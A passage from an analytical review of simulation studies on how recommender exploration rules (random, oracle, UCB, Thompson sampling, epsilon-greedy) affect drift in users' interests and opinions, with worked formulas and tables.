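Jiang and colleagues also estimate each policy's speed in the long run. Once a user clicks an item every time, each showing adds δ, so the change in interest is roughly δ times the number of showings. Random shows each item in 5% of steps, which gives a speed of

√(Σ δ²) × 5/100,

or about 0.003 per step with 100 typical values of δ. The Oracle settles on five items and shows them at every step. If their values of δ are typical, the speed is √(δ₁² + … + δ₅²), or about 0.013. The five largest of 100 values run from about 0.0090 to 0.0098, which gives the Optimal Oracle a speed of about 0.021.

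At 5,000 steps, Random has shown each item about 250 times and is still far from its long-run speed. For an item with a δ of 0.005 and a starting interest of 0.5, the formula gives a rise of 1.25, but the expected rise is only about 0.4 because the user still skips the item often. Leaving out the items with a negative δ also lowers Random's long-run speed to about 0.002. The oracles approach their long-run speed much sooner because they concentrate on a few items, so the gap between them and Random at step 5,000 should be wider than the formulas predict.

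For UCB and Thompson sampling, Jiang and colleagues give a single formula for the speed, √(Σ δ²) / √m*, where m* is the number of items that are close to the best. This can't be exactly right, because with m* = 5 it gives about 0.026, which is faster than the Optimal Oracle and faster than any choice of five items could produce. If we assume that the rule divides its five showings per step evenly among m* items, we get a consistent formula, 5 × 0.0058 / √m*, where 0.0058 is the typical size of δ. The speed is then 0.013 for five items, which matches the Oracle, 0.009 for ten, and 0.003 for all 100, which matches Random.

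### Why UCB was slower than Thompson sampling

UCB must show every item once before it shows any item twice. With 100 items and five showings per step, this takes 20 steps out of 5,000, so it explains little of the gap in the main experiment. The size of the bonus matters much more. Jiang and colleagues use a bonus of

√(2 ln(1 + t ln² t) / n),

where t is the step and n is the number of times the system has shown the item. At step 5,000, an item with 100 showings has a bonus of about 0.5, on a scale where the click rate itself can only run from 0 to 1. Thompson sampling's draws for the same item have a standard deviation of at most 0.05.

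Suppose the user has clicked a favourite item all 1,000 times it was shown. Its UCB score is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16. An item the user clicks half the time scores higher than that until it has been shown about 59 times. Showing each of the other 95 items 59 times would use more than a fifth of the run's 25,000 showings. Thompson sampling effectively stops showing such an item much earlier. After ten showings and five clicks, the chance that the item's draw exceeds 0.95 is about six in a million.

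UCB's lower degeneracy speed may reflect only a delay. Degeneracy speed is an average since the start, so a slow start lowers it for a long time. A rule that did nothing for 1,000 steps and then moved interests by 0.013 per step would score 20% below one that moved them at that rate from the start when measured at step 5,000, but only 5% below at step 20,000. The shared formula and the finding that both rules soon narrow to about five items suggest that UCB is catching up in this way.

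But m* may differ between the two rules, because they handle near-ties differently. Suppose that at step 5,000 one item has 950 clicks from 1,000 showings and another has 80 clicks from 100, and that the user's interest in both has grown so much that they now click either one nearly every time. UCB scores the first at 1.11 and the second at 1.31, so it shows the second until it catches up. Thompson sampling draws a higher value for the second less than once in 10,000 tries, so it keeps showing the first. UCB could therefore keep spreading its showings over more items, which would keep its speed permanently lower. The formula and the 5,000-step runs cannot show how much of the gap would remain.

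### A little noise makes the Oracle faster

The Oracle always shows the user's current favourites, and adding a little randomness to it made interests move faster. Jiang and colleagues added a random number between −ε and ε to each interest before the Oracle ranked the items, trying values of ε from 0 to 10 over 20,000 steps. (This ε is a width, not the probability in epsilon-greedy.) Interests moved faster with a small amount of noise than with none, but as the noise increased further, the speed fell steadily.

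Noise can help the Oracle find the item that changes the user fastest, as an example with two items shows. Item A starts with an interest of 1 and a δ of 0.002, and item B starts at 0.9 with a δ of 0.01. Without noise, an Oracle that shows one item per step will usually stay with A and leave interest in B unchanged. With ε = 0.5, B comes out ahead in about 40% of steps. Each showing of B raises interest in it by an average of about 0.004, compared with 0.001 for A, so B catches up after roughly 90 steps and then gets most of the showings.

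With much more noise, the Oracle can't keep choosing B after finding it. At ε = 10, the noise can outweigh a difference in interest of up to 20, while starting interests differ by at most 2, so for a long time the Oracle chooses almost at random.

This result suggests that more exploration doesn't always reduce drift. Random trials slow drift by spreading exposure across the catalogue, but they also speed it up by revealing the items to which the user responds most strongly. Adding a little exploration to a very greedy system might speed drift up more than it slows it. However, the experiment adds noise to a system that has perfect information about the user's interests, while a real system with poor estimates is already noisy.

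### Larger catalogues

Jiang and colleagues then varied the size of the candidate pool from 10 to 10,000 items. Larger pools made both oracles faster and the other three policies slower. The long-run formulas give a sense of the scale:

| Items in the pool | Optimal Oracle, per step | Random, per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.0009 | 24 |
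| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.0003 | 77 |

With ten items and five showings per step, even Random shows each item half the time, so the choice of policy hardly matters. It matters a great deal with 10,000 items, because the larger pool gives the Optimal Oracle more items with extreme values of δ, while Random spreads the same number of showings over more items.

Of the three policies that Jiang and colleagues plotted over time (the Optimal Oracle, UCB and Thompson sampling), UCB slowed drift the most when the pool was large. With 10,000 items, drift under UCB did not speed up within 5,000 steps. UCB needs 2,000 steps to show every item once. After that, an item shown once still gets a bonus of about 5, which ranks it above an item that the user clicked all three times it was shown. By step 5,000, UCB has shown each item only two or three times on average and has barely begun to use what it has learned.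 Thompson sampling does not have to show every item before repeating one. An item clicked on its first showing becomes about twice as likely as an untried item to produce a very high draw, so early favourites come back sooner.

When drift is slow in this way, users also get worse recommendations, because a recommender that is still working through its catalogue shows them items they don't especially like. In this simulation, Random would start with about 2.5 clicks per step and the Oracle with about 3.6, and the gap would widen as interests grew.

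### Catalogues that keep growing

A large pool only postpones the problem, because the rule eventually finishes exploring. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the effect of growing the pool. It held 100 + 5t^η items at step t, with η set to 0, 0.5 or 1. Over 10,000 steps, the pool stayed at 105 items with the lowest setting and grew to 600 and 50,100 with the other two. They measured the largest change in interest in any single item, averaged over 10 runs.

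| Recommender | Pool grows to 600 (η = 0.5) | Pool grows to 50,100 (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle and Oracle | Interest keeps running away | Interest keeps running away |
| Thompson sampling | Interest keeps running away | Levels off |
| UCB | Nearly levels off, with a slight upward tilt | Levels off |
| Random | Levels off | Levels off |

UCB succeeds at η = 1 because five new items arrive at every step and it fills its five places with untried items first. It therefore never shows an item twice, and no interest can change by more than 0.01. However, it also never uses clicks to choose what to recommend.

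At η = 0.5 the explanation is different. Jiang and colleagues credit UCB's rule of showing untried items first, but that rule accounts for only 600 of the 50,000 showings. UCB's wide bonus probably has a larger effect. If UCB shows each of the 500 new items 50 or 60 times before it stops favoring them, those items account for at least half of all showings.

Thompson sampling needs many new items to displace a user's favourites, because each new item has only a modest chance of outranking one. The draw for an untried item is uniform between 0 and 1. With 100 untried items, the fifth-highest of their draws averages about 0.95, and a strong favourite can compete with that. With 10,000, it averages 0.9995, and new items displace most favourites.

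Random's result at η = 0.5 may not hold over longer runs. An item that was in the pool from the start gets about 128 showings in the first 10,000 steps, too few to change the user's interest in it by more than 1.3. After a million steps it has had about 1,840 showings, and interest in an item with a large δ could be well above 10. With η = 1, the same item gets about six showings in 10,000 steps and 11 in a million. Linear growth therefore comes close to preventing extreme interests, which sublinear growth only delays.

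Jiang and colleagues conclude that the best remedies are continuous random exploration and a pool of items that grows at least linearly. Few real catalogues could meet the second condition, because new items help only if they appeal to new interests.

### Where epsilon-greedy fits

The five policies don't include epsilon-greedy, which is probably the most relevant rule in practice. Che (2025) writes in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* that modern recommenders typically explore uniformly, as epsilon-greedy does, because such rules are simple and work with existing machine-learning models. Che's method chooses how much traffic to give random items by minimising expected regret, which doesn't include drift.

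Khritankov and Pilkevich ran the closest thing to a replication of the original experiment. Using only positive values of δ, they compared epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1), Thompson sampling, random choice and a policy equivalent to the Oracle. In runs of 2,000 steps with added noise of up to 3 in either direction, interests grew under all four policies, but much more slowly under random choice. This confirms random choice's place at the bottom of the ranking. They didn't test UCB or rank epsilon-greedy against Thompson sampling.

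The long-run formulas give rough estimates of the speed of drift. With 100 items, five shown per step and ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy system that has settled on five favourites shows each of them in 90.5% of steps and each other item in 0.5%. If the favourites have typical values of δ, the user's interests drift at 0.0117 per step, compared with 0.0129 for a system that never explores. Raising ε to 0.5 would lower the speed to about 0.007. The reduction is nearly proportional to ε, so the amounts of random exploration a business might tolerate would leave most of the drift in place.

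Even that small reduction is uncertain. Over 5,000 steps, the random trials show each neglected item about 25 times. Some of those items may have a larger δ than the current favourites, so the trials, like noise in the Oracle, could lead the system to an item that changes the user faster.

### How the measure and the assumptions shape the ranking

Degeneracy speed gives more weight to concentrated change. Suppose two users start with an interest of 0 in every item and each click on 1,000 showings, with each click raising interest in the item shown by 0.01. If the first user sees only one item, interest in it reaches 10 and the distance is 10. If the second user's showings are spread evenly over ten items, interest in each reaches 1 and the distance is only 3.2. Yet the second user's behaviour has changed more. The first user's click rate has risen from 50% to nearly 100% on one item, a total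 of about 50 percentage points, while the second user's has risen from 50% to 73% on each of ten items, a total of about 230. A rule such as UCB, which spreads its showings widely, therefore looks better by this measure than it might by others. The right measure depends on whether the worry is one obsession or a broad change in tastes.

Where Thompson sampling ranks depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. Beta(1, 1) gives an untried item a 10% chance of drawing a value above 0.9. On many real platforms people click on only a small share of what they see, so a designer might choose Beta(1, 9), whose average is 10%. The chance of a draw above 0.9 is then one in a billion, and a system with a strong favourite would almost never try anything new. With Beta(9, 1) the chance is 61%, and the system would explore eagerly. UCB's bonus is adjustable too, so a claim that Thompson sampling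 is faster than UCB is about two particular settings.

The simulation also treats items as independent. If 100 items belong to ten topics, and a click on one cooking post raises interest in all cooking posts, Random behaves as though the pool held ten items, and its long-run speed rises from about 0.003 to 0.009. Grouping items this way would also cause UCB to lose some of its advantage, because switching to another cooking post would no longer mean trying a different interest.

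The simulation is also limited by having only one user. A real recommender pools data from many people, so it can learn about a new item from some users and exploit that knowledge with others, who would experience much less exploration than the simulated user did. Pooling can also affect individuals and the whole population in opposite ways, which a model of one user can't represent. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier findings that recommenders can widen what each person explores while concentrating total demand on fewer items.

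### What newer simulators add

Later researchers have mostly built richer simulated users and paid less attention to the exploration rule. Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Drift*, simulated 2,000 users choosing between "harmful" and "neutral" items. Each user has three parameters. Resistance is the probability that the user ignores the recommendations and chooses from the whole catalogue. Inertia is the probability that a user choosing from the recommended list follows the system's scores rather than their own taste. Randomness is the probability that a user who ignores the list picks arbitrarily, for instance because of a friend's suggestion or a misclick.

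They simulated 100 choices for each user, repeated this 50 times, and compared the results with a world that had no recommender. This is a better baseline than a random feed, which still influences the people who see it. One of their two measures is the change in the harmful share of a user's history. If 2 of a user's first 20 items were harmful and 20 of the next 100 are, the share rises from 10% to about 18%. The other measure follows the chains of items that a user tends to move through. It is

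P(H→H) × P(N→H) − P(N→N) × P(H→N),

where P(N→H), for example, is the probability that a random walk starting on a neutral item ends on a harmful one. The score runs from −1, for a user whose paths always end on neutral items, to 1, for a user whose paths always end on harmful ones.

Coppolillo and colleagues found more drift when users had low resistance and high inertia. Drift also depended on the mix of users. When 90% of the population had mixed tastes, the recommender moved users at both ends a long way, because the mixed users linked the two kinds of content in its data. The drift almost disappeared when the three groups were the same size. A model with one user and independent items would not capture this cause of drift.

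Raising users' randomness from 1% to 10% led people with mostly neutral histories to consume slightly more harmful content, but it didn't change the path-based score. Random choices added odd items to people's histories without drawing people into longer sequences of similar items. If the same holds for random choices by the system, occasional exploration may do less harm than we would expect from a simple count of exposures.

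The simulation in *Algorithmic Drift* can't rank exploration rules because it uses only one recommender, RecVAE, which was trained once and then given each user's growing history. The users' underlying tastes also stay fixed, so only their consumption drifts. This corresponds to what Jiang and colleagues call a filter bubble, not an echo chamber. A 2025 journal version of the paper adds real-world data.

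In other simulators, the user does the exploring. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), simulated users follow written prompts, such as to seek out items that don't match their tastes or to rely heavily on the system, which retrains on their choices after each round. In *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), language models play users who start with three interests each. Surprisingly, recommendations ended up most diverse when the first videos all matched those interests. One simulated user interested in history watched a video about Soviet leaders, then skipped the next history video because it was about something else. If real interests divide this way, their number isn't fixed, and neither simple pool sizes nor a fixed list of topics describes them well.

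*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) comes closer to testing exploration. The platform picks a new random item every five steps, and one of its 100 users adjusts how often they click in response to what they see. Over 40 steps and 1,000 trials, the random items temporarily pulled this user's opinion away from its original value. They also helped the platform find content closer to the user's opinion, which gave the user less reason to click less often.

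None of these studies repeats the comparison between UCB and Thompson sampling, so that part of the ranking still depends on the original simulation. Researchers could repeat the comparison in *T-RECS* (2021), an open-source simulator in which a user's tastes rotate towards each item they choose. Even this default rule would test whether the ranking holds for a different kind of user, one whose tastes change direction but not size and so can't grow without limit. Researchers can also replace the rule with their own.

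### A user for whom random choice is the worst

There is good reason to doubt that it would always hold. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* analyses a user whose tastes move part of the way towards every item shown, clicked or not. The system predicts a rating for each item and shows it with a probability proportional to e^(a × rating). At a = 0 the system chooses uniformly at random, and a larger a means more exploitation.

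Under random choice, this user's tastes end up at the average of all items in the catalogue, wherever they started. Under strong exploitation, they can end up at one of several points, depending partly on where they started. In an example with three items, at coordinates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), simulated users with different starting tastes converged to one point when a was 7 and to different points when a was 8.

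Suppose a user's tastes start at (1, 0) and the system has already learned them. Uniform random choice eventually moves those tastes to the average of the three items, about (0.57, 0.57), a distance of 0.71. A fairly greedy system (a = 8) eventually moves them only 0.15, to about (0.94, 0.14). Random choice therefore causes nearly five times as much drift for this user.

The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about how showing an item affects a user. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a rarely shown item has little effect, and repetition drives interest to an extreme. In the other model, every showing pulls the user towards the item, so a varied feed pulls them towards the middle. Random choice therefore protects users from extreme interests in the first model, but makes their interests less distinctive in the second.

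## Does more randomness keep people's opinions where they were?

People often start with an opinion and keep returning to it, but most models of interests leave out this anchor. The anchor changes the effect of random recommendations. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models one reader with such an anchor and one news site that learns from clicks.

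The reader has an opinion o on a single issue, say a proposed tram line, running from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). The starting opinion o₀, called the prejudice, never stops pulling. Each article is either for the tram line (p = 1) or against it (p = −1), and after each one the opinion becomes

oₜ₊₁ = αo₀ + βoₜ + γpₜ.

α, β and γ are the weights on the reader's prejudice, the reader's current opinion and the article, respectively. They are non-negative and add up to 1, so the opinion stays on the scale. Readers are more likely to click on articles they agree with. They click on an article in favour with probability (1 + op)/2, so a reader with an opinion of 0.2 clicks on 60% of articles in favour and 40% of articles against. Rossi and colleagues assume that seeing the headline is enough to influence the opinion, so clicking has no further effect on it.

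The site tracks the share of each side's articles that the reader has clicked. It shows the side with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and the other side with probability ε. This is epsilon-greedy with ε defined slightly differently. Half of all random picks land on the leading side, so ε = 0.05 here means a random pick 10% of the time, and ε = 0.5 means every pick is uniformly random.

### Where the opinion settles

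In the simulations, nearly every run ended with a clear majority of articles on one side, and chance could decide which side. With α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.7 and ε = 0.05, a reader with a prejudice of 0.3 sometimes got mostly articles in favour and sometimes mostly articles against. In one run, the articles against led at first but then lost their lead.

The long-run average opinion is easy to find once one side leads for good. If that side is in favour, the average position of the articles is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. The average opinion stops changing when o = αo₀ + βo + γ(1 − 2ε), which gives

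o = (αo₀ + γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ).

If the opposing articles lead, the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus. The reader with a prejudice of 0.3 therefore ends up at either 0.6 or −0.3. Rossi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of 21 prejudice values, and the results clustered closely around the values given by these two formulas.

For a reader with α = γ and a prejudice of 0.2, the click rate is 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)o/2 when the articles in favour lead.

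| ε | Articles in favour | Long-run opinion | Change from 0.2 | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.55 | +0.35 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.35 | +0.15 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.50 |

More randomness moves the reader's opinion from 0.55 back towards their prejudice of 0.2, but full randomness moves it below 0.2. Full randomness produces an even mix of articles with an average position of 0, which pulls a mildly favourable reader towards the middle. Only ε = 0.4 leaves the average opinion unchanged, because the resulting 60/40 mix has an average position equal to the reader's prejudice.

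The first row is also relevant to UCB and Thompson sampling. Both explore less as evidence builds up, so in the long run they would treat this reader much as a rule with ε = 0 does. Neither would keep this opinion where it was, however they rank for interests.

Even at ε = 0.4, the opinion is steady only on average. With β = 0.7, it fluctuates around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, compared with 0.09 at ε = 0.05. The fluctuation is larger because a mixed feed keeps moving the opinion in both directions. The opinions of readers who respond more slowly would fluctuate less.

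### No single setting suits everyone

For a reader on the favourable side, the long-run opinion equals the prejudice o₀ when ε = (1 − o₀)/2. This amount of randomness depends only on the prejudice, not on the weights α and γ. It is 0.5 for a neutral reader and 0.1 for one with a prejudice of 0.8.

For people with strong views, this reverses the usual advice. If α = γ, a reader who starts at 0.8 ends up at 0.85 with ε = 0.05 but at 0.40 with a random feed, so the random feed moves this reader eight times as far.

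Suppose prejudices are spread evenly from −1 to 1, α = γ, and all readers settle on the side they started on. The average distance between prejudice and long-run opinion is then about 0.21 at ε = 0.05, 0.13 at ε = 0.25 and 0.25 at ε = 0.5. Of the three, the moderate amount of randomness keeps opinions closest to prejudices, and full randomness moves them furthest away.

That comparison flatters the low setting, since some readers end up on the other side. Rossi and colleagues show that the articles against can keep their lead only if

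o₀ < (γ/α)(1 − 2ε).

With α = γ and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.9, so nearly anyone on the favourable side could end up opposed after a few unlucky clicks. The reader with a prejudice of 0.2 would move to −0.35, a change of 0.55. At ε = 0.25 the limit falls to 0.5, and above ε = 0.4 this reader is safe from such a reversal. Simulations of 5,000 steps with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 closely matched the predicted limit of 0.45. Preventing these reversals is a better argument for randomness than its effect on the average opinion, because it helps people with both mild and strong views.

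A site could in principle give each reader a different exploration rate ε, but this requires knowing the reader's prejudice, and by the time the site has collected much data, the reader's opinion has already changed. Policies designed to keep preferences from changing have the same problem.

### What the site gives up

Rossi and colleagues conclude that randomness reduces the effect on opinions but also reduces clicks. They define "opinion distortion" as the difference between the long-run opinion and what it would have been with a random feed. By this definition, a random feed has zero distortion, even though it moves the reader in the table from 0.2 to 0.1. At ε = 0.05, the distortion is 0.45, but the reader has moved only 0.35 from where they started. The conclusion holds relative to a random feed, but it doesn't show that randomness preserves the original opinion.

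Writing D for the distortion on the favourable side, the gain in click rate over a random feed is

½(α/γ)o₀D + ½((α + γ)/γ)D².

This curve doesn't depend on ε, which only selects a point on it. For the reader in the table, the curve simplifies to 0.1D + D². Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.15 reduces D by 0.1 and lowers the click rate by 9 percentage points. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 also reduces D by 0.1 but lowers the click rate by only 2 points. A site that personalises heavily would therefore lose more clicks from its first reductions in D than from later ones of the same size.

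Most of the gain in clicks over a random feed depends on changing this reader's mind. If articles had no influence (γ = 0), the reader's opinion would stay at 0.2 and the click rate at ε = 0.05 would be 59%, rather than the actual 75%. For a neutral reader, the entire gain depends on changing their mind. Rossi and colleagues tested 116 combinations of weights with ε = 0.05, and the neutral reader's click rate rose from 50% when articles had zero weight to about 90% when prejudice had zero weight.

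De Pasquale and colleagues found a similar conflict in 200 simulated trials with two groups of users whose starting opinions differed slightly. Occasional random content weakened the feedback loop that pushed the groups apart, but the designer had to balance this benefit against engagement.

### Does a headline persuade someone who skips it?

A random feed's pull towards the middle depends on the assumption that people are influenced by headlines they don't click. Rossi and colleagues call this assumption conservative, since people influenced only by what they read would choose articles they agree with and become more biased.

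A short calculation supports them for a personalised feed. If only clicked articles change the opinion, the reader in the table ends up at roughly 0.59 instead of 0.55 when ε = 0.05. A random feed, however, no longer moves the average opinion. A reader at 0.2 who sees equal numbers of articles on each side clicks on 60% of those in favour and 40% of those against, so the articles they read have an average position of 0.2. With this click rule, the average position of what people read always equals their current opinion, wherever they start.

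Full randomness either draws everyone towards the middle or leaves everyone's average opinion unchanged, depending on whether headlines affect readers who skip them. Real readers probably fall between these two cases. The answer may also differ between a news site, where the headline states the argument, and a video site, where it often doesn't.

### When everyone sees the same random content

Both versions of this reader move towards the articles that influence them. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already agree with and away from content they dislike. In this model, random content splits a population into two opposite camps.

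They represent a person's opinions on several topics as an arrow u of length 1, with one coordinate per topic. The fixed length means that caring more about one topic leaves less room for the others. Each piece of content is also an arrow of length 1, v. After seeing it, the person's new opinion points in the direction of

u + η⟨u, v⟩v,

where η is the strength of the influence and ⟨u, v⟩ measures agreement, from −1 to 1. If agreement is negative, the last term pushes the person away from v.

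Suppose the two topics are the tram line and later school hours. Ana favours both but cares more about the tram, so her arrow is 30° from the pro-tram direction. Ben favours later school hours and mildly opposes the tram, which puts him at 120°, 90° from Ana. With η = 1, a pro-tram article moves Ana to 16° and Ben to 139°, so they end up 123° apart. If they had both seen an article for later school hours instead, Ana would have moved to 49° and Ben to 106°, leaving them 57° apart.

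One article widens the gap by 33° and the other narrows it by 33°. Hązła and colleagues prove more generally that if the content points in a uniformly random direction, the expected angle between two people after the next item equals the current angle. Because the angle also stays between 0° and 180°, it must eventually settle at some value. That value can't be strictly between these limits, because random content would always have some chance of changing the angle by a sizeable amount. So with probability 1, every pair of people ends up in full agreement or full opposition.

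It follows from the same balance that the chance of two people ending up with opposite opinions is the angle between their starting opinions divided by 180°. That is one half for Ana and Ben, and one third for two people who start 60° apart. If the starting opinions are spread symmetrically, the two camps are about equal in size. The camps' opinions also keep changing direction as new content arrives, so their members don't keep their starting opinions.

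Under the rule of Rossi and colleagues, the same experiment brings people's opinions closer together. If two readers with α = γ start at 0.8 and −0.8 and see the same random articles, the articles contribute equally to both opinions and cancel out of the difference, which shrinks from 1.6 to 0.8. Identical random content can therefore halve a disagreement or make it total, depending on how people react to views they dislike.

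The result also depends on everyone seeing the same item. If each person received separate random content, the opinions in the model of Hązła and colleagues would wander independently and no camps would form. The population would stay varied, but individuals would still move away from their original opinions. A real platform could explore in either way, by testing a new video on everyone at once or by drawing a different one for each user.

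The model makes strong assumptions. An item and its exact opposite have the same effect on a person, so nobody is persuaded directly by an opposing argument. Hązła and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fit some research in which exposure to conflicting views reduced polarisation. The model also has nothing like the prejudice to anchor opinions, and no new people arrive with opinions of their own.

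Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (2021), asked whether the result depended on the exact update rule and on uniform content, and proved strong polarisation in some related models too. Alidou, Baligács and Hazła, in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (2025), removed the outside content and let people influence one another by the same kind of rule. They proved that the population still splits into two opposite groups whenever there are two or more topics.

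### Stable polls, changed people

Polarisation describes a population, and it can stay the same while individuals change a great deal. A site that serves neutral readers under the rule of Rossi and colleagues would send about half of them to each side, so their average opinion would stay at zero. A survey that also measured the spread of opinions would detect this split but miss other changes.

In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) applied the same update rule to a whole population, with opinions and content that can take any value on a line. Their system shows each user a random item every T steps and otherwise repeats the item that got the best response from that user. They solved the two extreme cases exactly.

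If the system explores only once, at the start, each user sees a single random item forever. The user's opinion settles at

ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀, with η = α/(1 − β),

where x₀ is the starting opinion and u₀ is the item. (This η is the lasting weight of the starting opinion, not the strength of influence in the model of Hązła and colleagues.) If the system explores at every step, the user sees a stream of random items, which partly cancel out.

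Suppose opinions and items both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and people are easily swayed, with α = 0.03 and β = 0.7, so that η = 0.1. The formulas then give:

| Exploration | Typical change in one person | Spread of opinions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the start | 1.27 | 0.91 |
| At every step | 0.98 | 0.39 |

The typical change is the root-mean-square distance between a person's first and last opinion. With a single random item, this distance is larger than the population's original spread, yet the spread falls by only 9%, so people have in effect swapped places. With constant exploration, people move somewhat less, but they all move towards the middle, which makes the change in the population obvious. A regulator who relied on opinion polls would therefore worry more about constant exploration, even though individual opinions change more with a single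 random item.

This contrast holds only if the catalogue's range of views resembles the population's. If the content leans one way, the population moves with it, and a poll will show the shift. Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated cases between the two extremes, with T from 1 to 21. When people had little attachment to their starting opinions, the settings with the largest individual changes had the smallest population changes. This pattern weakened as attachment grew.

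Their analysis also explains why rare exploration does little for a person who has already drifted. If items are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the chance that a random item is closer to the user than the current one equals the distance between the user and the current item, provided the user isn't too near an end of the scale. For a user at 0.3 who keeps seeing an item at 0.5, that chance is 20%. If β = 0.7 and the user has no attachment to the original opinion, four more steps with the same item shrink the distance to about 0.05 and the chance to about 5%. So the longer the system waits before trying a random item, the closer the user moves to the current item and the less likely the random item is to replace it.

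Polarisation can fall because many people have changed their opinions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System and Users' Opinion* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) extends the model of Rossi and colleagues to 500 users with an endless feed, using a recommender that combines each user's history with what is popular. In one run of 1,000 steps with 21 pieces of content, an item with a position of 0.1 went viral, collecting over 100,000 more likes than any other. By the end, opinions had gathered between 0 and 0.2. Davidson and Ye correctly count this as a reduction in polarisation, but a user who started at −0.8 and joined that group changed their mind on the issue. They expect that an extreme item would gather people in the same way, although the items that went viral in their simulations were always close to neutral.

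They also found that adding variety to the available content did little to change opinions. A wider catalogue is different from exploration, because a system that personalises well can still recommend only a small part of it. In the main simulations of the full paper, *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), content strongly influenced people and they were only mildly attached to their first opinions, so the result wasn't simply due to stubborn users.

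Random suggestions of whom to follow can have a similar effect. In the simulations in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026), random recommendations led a population with evenly spread opinions to converge on one extreme, with either extreme equally likely. Measured polarisation was low because everyone had become extreme in the same direction.

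### Users who notice and click less

People may also defend their opinions themselves. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh simulate a recommender that shows a random item every five steps, and they have one user click less after a large change in opinion.

All 100 users start with an opinion of −1. When a user clicks, their new opinion is weighted 40% to their starting opinion, 10% to their contacts' average opinion and 50% to the item. Without a click, the weights are 80% for their starting opinion and 20% for their contacts' average. Ninety-nine users click on everything. The last user's click probability starts at 0.9 and is divided by 1.05 whenever their opinion is at least 0.3 away from where it began. At some steps, the platform draws a random item uniformly from between −1 and 1 and shows it to everyone. At the other steps, it repeats the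 item with the highest click rate so far.

At the start, clicking on any item above −0.4 takes this user past the limit, and 70% of random items are above −0.4. The user's click probability falls slowly, halving after about 14 such breaches. Even so, the user stayed closer to −1 on average than one who kept clicking at the original rate.

The difference between the two was smaller than on a platform that never explores. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh attribute this to exploration finding items that suit users better. A simpler explanation is that the platform without exploration showed only items at 1, the furthest possible from these users, so almost any random item would be closer to their opinions. The platform also could learn little about what suited anyone, because 99 users clicked on everything and the last user's click probability depended on past drift, not on the item. The result is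 therefore weak evidence that exploration helps a platform respect people's opinions.

Clicking less only partly protects a user's opinion, because the other users' opinions keep changing. With the same weights and a feed fixed at 1, the other users end up at about 0.11 in the long run, according to the paper's formulas. A user who keeps a click probability of 0.9 ends up at about 0.02. A user who cuts back eventually stops clicking, but still ends up at about −0.78 instead of −1 because of contact with the others.

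An earlier version of the model, in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, has no contacts, and its platform explores by showing random items every 18 steps. These items caused sudden jumps in the opinions of users who were still clicking. The jump also made a user with a limit on acceptable drift cut their clicking further.

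## Can a system learn a person's tastes without changing them?

Every random item in these models both shows the platform how a person reacts and changes that person's tastes. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) asked whether a personalised recommender could learn people's tastes without changing them much. They found that this goal is very different from earning high ratings. In their model, a system can earn high ratings with almost no information about a person, because the person comes to like whatever it shows.

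### Why high ratings come easily

The model uses the biased-assimilation rule of Hązła and colleagues, but gives each person a separate feed. The person's arrow, p, now stands for tastes in attributes of the items, such as how comic or violent a film is, and each item has an arrow q. The person's rating of an item, called the affinity, is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. As before, after the person sees q, their arrow points in the direction of

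p + η(p·q)q,

where η is the step size, so people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

Suppose the system shows one item over and over. If a₀ is the starting affinity and aₜ the affinity after t showings, then

1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a₀² − 1).

With η = 0.1 and a starting affinity of 0.5, the right-hand side falls from 3 to 0.066 after 20 showings, which gives an affinity of 0.97. (The paper's proposition prints the exponent as −t, which would give 0.83, but its proof derives −2t.)

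| Showings | Affinity, starting at 0.5 | Affinity, starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Even an item the person barely likes becomes a favourite with enough repetition, but an item that starts at −0.5 falls to −0.97 after 20 showings.

The best possible rating is 1, so regret is the total shortfall from 1. For the item that starts at 0.5, the shortfall adds up to about 4.5 however long the feed runs. In an ordinary bandit, where tastes stay fixed, an item rated 0.5 below the best would add 500 to the regret over 1,000 rounds.

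The system only has to find out whether the person's affinity for an item is positive or negative. Dean and Morgenstern do this with an explore-then-commit rule. The rule picks at random between two items that point in sufficiently different directions, one liked and one disliked. It shows the chosen item a set number of times, then keeps it if the ratings sum to at least zero and otherwise switches permanently to the other item. Regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

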